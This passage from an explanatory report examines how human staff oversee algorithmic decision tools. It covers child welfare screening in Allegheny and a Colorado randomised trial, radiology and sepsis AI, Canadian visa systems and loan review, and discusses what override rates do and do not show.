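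This doesn't prove that workers noticed the wrong scores, because a screener who read the records and never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern. The records still contained the family's true history. But the workers as a group did not ignore the tool. After its launch they still investigated around 45 per cent of all cases, but the share they investigated among cases with a correct removal score of 18 or more rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They most likely treated the score as one piece of evidence and kept reading the rest.

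De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could still hear the call and open the original records, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. New staff who have never worked without a score might do worse. The tool did not explain its scores. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

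The workers' discretion also affected fairness. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research group's summary of its own study, reports that workers reduced racial disparities in the tool's scores. One worker, for example, considered someone's imprisonment ten years earlier irrelevant to the present. Rittenhouse (2026), by contrast, credits the tool with reducing disparities between Black and White children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home.

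The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. GroupLens compared workers who had the tool with the tool's scores alone, while Rittenhouse studied what changed when workers received the tool. Both findings would be true if workers with the tool treated the two groups more equally than either the workers or the tool would alone.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny evidence can't show whether the tool made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this for a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial lasted 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest reports and decided which families to investigate. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within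 two years, but only for families chosen at random.

Staff in Colorado knew more about their tool than staff in Allegheny did. They knew what it predicted, and that it used past records but not the current allegation. They could look up most of those records themselves. Their training included examples of when not to follow the score. In one, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would score low, yet state law required an investigation. In another, a child would score high because of a long history, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect. But nobody explained why a particular child's score was high or low.

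Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require them to. Teams recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. They looked it up after someone had read the allegation aloud, so they already had the current evidence in mind when they saw it.

The researchers measured harm by counting later hospital visits of six kinds associated with maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, or roughly 13 per 100 children instead of 17. An index of all six kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations.

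These results are promising but not conclusive. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5 per cent of the time for the index and about 7 per cent of the time for injuries. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear effect on later reports or removals. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in gaps between demographic groups, but the researchers have since traced that result to a statistical software problem, and the corrected reduction is not significant.

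### Why the Colorado teams did better

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the tool, and the share hardly varied with the score in either group. So the result wasn't due to teams investigating more of the children with high scores.

With the tool, teams chose different children to investigate at a given level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6 per cent without it. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when teams had the tool. Investigations can't explain that difference, so it suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

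When teams had the tool, their notes were somewhat more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior". The tool helped most in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider what had changed. If they are right, the tool improved decisions by directing people's attention, even when people did not do what a high score seemed to recommend.

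The notes are inconclusive because the changes were small and teams did not write down everything they discussed. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, simply reminded teams to think about the family's history.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had ignored its staff's judgement and investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Some of those children had not been investigated, so the researchers had to assume how much an investigation would have helped them. They also made other assumptions that favoured the tool. When they assumed realistic benefits from an investigation, teams with the tool still did better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that the tool helped staff than that teams using it did better than the tool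 would have done alone.

### Radiologists and a sepsis alert

Hospitals have had mixed results with tools whose workings staff don't understand. In a 2022 study, Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital using AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and assess bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain.

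Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They worked to relate each result to what they could see and already knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and largely left the results out of their decisions. All three groups had medical images to examine and the authority to disagree with the AI, so neither the images nor the authority can explain the difference.

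The study shows how radiologists used the results but not whether their diagnoses improved. A department may be right to ignore a poor tool.

In 2022, Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians at hospitals that had adopted a machine-learning system that alerts them to sepsis. Most knew little about how the system worked, but they saw it as a partner that supported their judgment. They came to trust it through experience with their own patients, experts' endorsement, and a design that left decisions to them.

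This trust could be misplaced, since interviews can't show how many false alerts clinicians rejected. But the interviews show that clinicians can use a tool every day without understanding its calculations. They could instead check an alert by examining the patient.

### Job centres, visas and loans

Public offices sometimes give staff much less freedom to act on what they know. Advisers in Poland's employment offices rarely changed the category an algorithm assigned to a job seeker. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes, so the rarity of changes does not show that advisers in those offices agreed with the algorithm.

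*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that Canada's immigration department uses. One sorts temporary visa applications by risk before officers deal with them. The other, Chinook, has condensed complicated files since 2018 so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and issued generic refusals that did not seem to address the applicant's evidence. The department replies that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it makes no decisions.

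An officer who reads only Chinook's simplified view may miss a letter that would give her a reason to disagree, whether or not Chinook counts as AI. She can still open the full file, but the simplified view is meant to save her from having to.

Das and colleagues studied government documents and applicants' discussions on Reddit. They found that applicants pieced together the criteria from each other's experiences because the official documents did not make decisions understandable to them. The study is good evidence of how the process looks from outside, but the researchers did not study officers at work, so we can't learn from it how often officers disagree with the risk labels.

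Canada's public register of government AI, which the government released in November 2025, also reveals little about how staff use these tools. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined the entries for all 409 systems and found that they describe technical capabilities but systematically leave out staff discretion, training and how people deal with uncertainty. The researchers did not inspect the systems themselves, so a department may train its staff well without mentioning it in the register. Anyone who wants to know whether officers merely approve a tool's outputs will have to ask the department.

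*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) used documents, roundtables and expert interviews to map what influences human reviewers of consumer loan decisions. It too objects to making reviewers liable for decisions they can't influence, and it adds handling special cases to the roles a reviewer can play. That role matters when comparing reviewers, because a loan officer who sees only unusual applications will probably overrule the system more often than an equally careful colleague who sees ordinary ones.

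### What an override rate can show

Critics often treat a low override rate as proof that staff rubber-stamp a tool's decisions. Whether it is depends first on how often the tool is wrong. Staff can't have corrected more errors than they made overrides, so the share of errors they caught can't be higher than

override rate ÷ tool's error rate.

Suppose that staff in an employment office change 1 per cent of the categories, or 10 in every 1,000.

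| Tool's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Most errors that staff could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| 2% | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 10% | 100 | 10 (10%) |

If staff overrode the tool in 10 of 1,000 cases and the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, they missed at least 90 of its 100 errors, and the office has a serious problem. If the tool is wrong in only 0.5 per cent of cases, staff may have caught all 5 errors, but at least 5 of their 10 overrides replaced a correct category.

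The office may not be able to calculate the error rate from its ordinary records. A lender learns which borrowers fail to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Employment offices and parole boards may not even have an agreed standard for what counts as an error.

Time per case can sometimes show whether staff are checking files properly, even without an error rate. If a file takes five minutes to read and staff close most files within one, they are not checking them properly, however good the tool is. But the office has to measure all the time spent on a file, including the time before the tool's output appears. The Colorado teams heard the allegation before they looked up the score, so a quick decision after seeing the score would not have meant that they had ignored the case.

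The office also needs to know what happens to staff who disagree. It could compare teams that handle similar cases under different managers. If one team changes 3 per cent of categories and another changes 0.2 per cent under a manager who questions every change, the second team's low rate is probably due more to the manager than to the tool.

A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either. In Allegheny, staff declined to investigate 34 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory. That is strong evidence against rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show that they declined the right cases.

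The Colorado trial shows why outcomes are a better guide than the number of disagreements. Teams chose not to investigate high-scoring children at about the same rate with and without the tool, so a manager who counted only disagreements would have seen almost no change. But among children with the maximum score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only 0.1 above it with the tool. The group was small, so the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that teams with the tool were right more often when they decided not to investigate a high-scoring child.

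Those figures are also relevant to whether to require staff to follow high scores. Without the tool, a rule requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20 might have protected some children whom teams had missed. Once teams could see the score, they seem to have found many of those children themselves, so the rule would have added investigations with little further benefit.

### Understanding, freedom or outside information

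Good oversight could depend mainly on whether overseers understand the tool, are free to disagree with it, or have information it lacks. Four of the cases are detailed enough to compare.

| Tool | What staff knew about it | Freedom to disagree | Other information | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Little, apart from their own theories | A supervisor had to approve rejections of the highest scores | The call and the original records | Decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones on screen |
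| Colorado trial | Its purpose, its inputs and what it left out | Complete | The allegation, the records and colleagues' views | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
| AI in three radiology departments | Little about how it reached its results | Radiologists decided | Their own reading of the images | One department regularly used the results |
| Sepsis alert | Little about how it worked | Clinicians decided | The patient's condition | Clinicians came to see it as a partner |

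A detailed understanding of the tool doesn't explain the results. Allegheny's workers had some mistaken ideas about the score but still made decisions that reflected families' true histories, and the Colorado teams received no reasons for individual scores.

Outside information is the best explanation. It allowed Allegheny's workers to avoid some of the errors caused by the software fault, and it gave the Colorado teams something to weigh against a family's history. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with evidence from another field. It studied five advisers at Georgia State University who used software that identified students at risk of failing. Notes from the advisers' 5,269 meetings show that they considered money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances that the software had no information about.

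The researchers tested whether an adviser's actions were related to students' later results among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If the adviser had relied only on those data, she would have had no basis for treating such students differently. The researchers estimate that about two in three interventions plausibly drew on information outside those data. They stress that this is not proof, because an adviser who helped students at random would produce the same statistical link if her help worked.

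Georgia State's programme, which also included more intensive advising, raised graduation rates by 7 per cent after six years. But Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial with significant benefits. Advisers at the other ten presumably met their students too, so information from outside the system can't be enough by itself.

All of the radiologists had the images, but only one department routinely compared the AI's results with them. Outside information also doesn't help people who aren't free to use it, as in the Polish offices where managers prohibited changes. Freedom to disagree therefore seems necessary, but it doesn't give a person a reason to reject one output rather than another.

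People still need to know what the tool leaves out. The Colorado teams could treat the score as a summary of the past and add what they knew about the present. In Allegheny, some workers believed that the tool ignored the type of allegation, or were unsure, although it has considered this to some extent since 2018. A screener who sees a high score and then adds her own concern about drug use may be counting the same allegation twice, as a judge can with past convictions. One sentence on the screen could prevent that mistake without explaining how the tool weighs hundreds of factors.

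No study has varied these conditions separately, and the successful cases had other things in common. The Colorado teams, for instance, discussed each family in a group and had to reach a unanimous decision. A caseworker deciding alone could have the same score, records and freedom to disagree, but no colleague to point out what she had missed.
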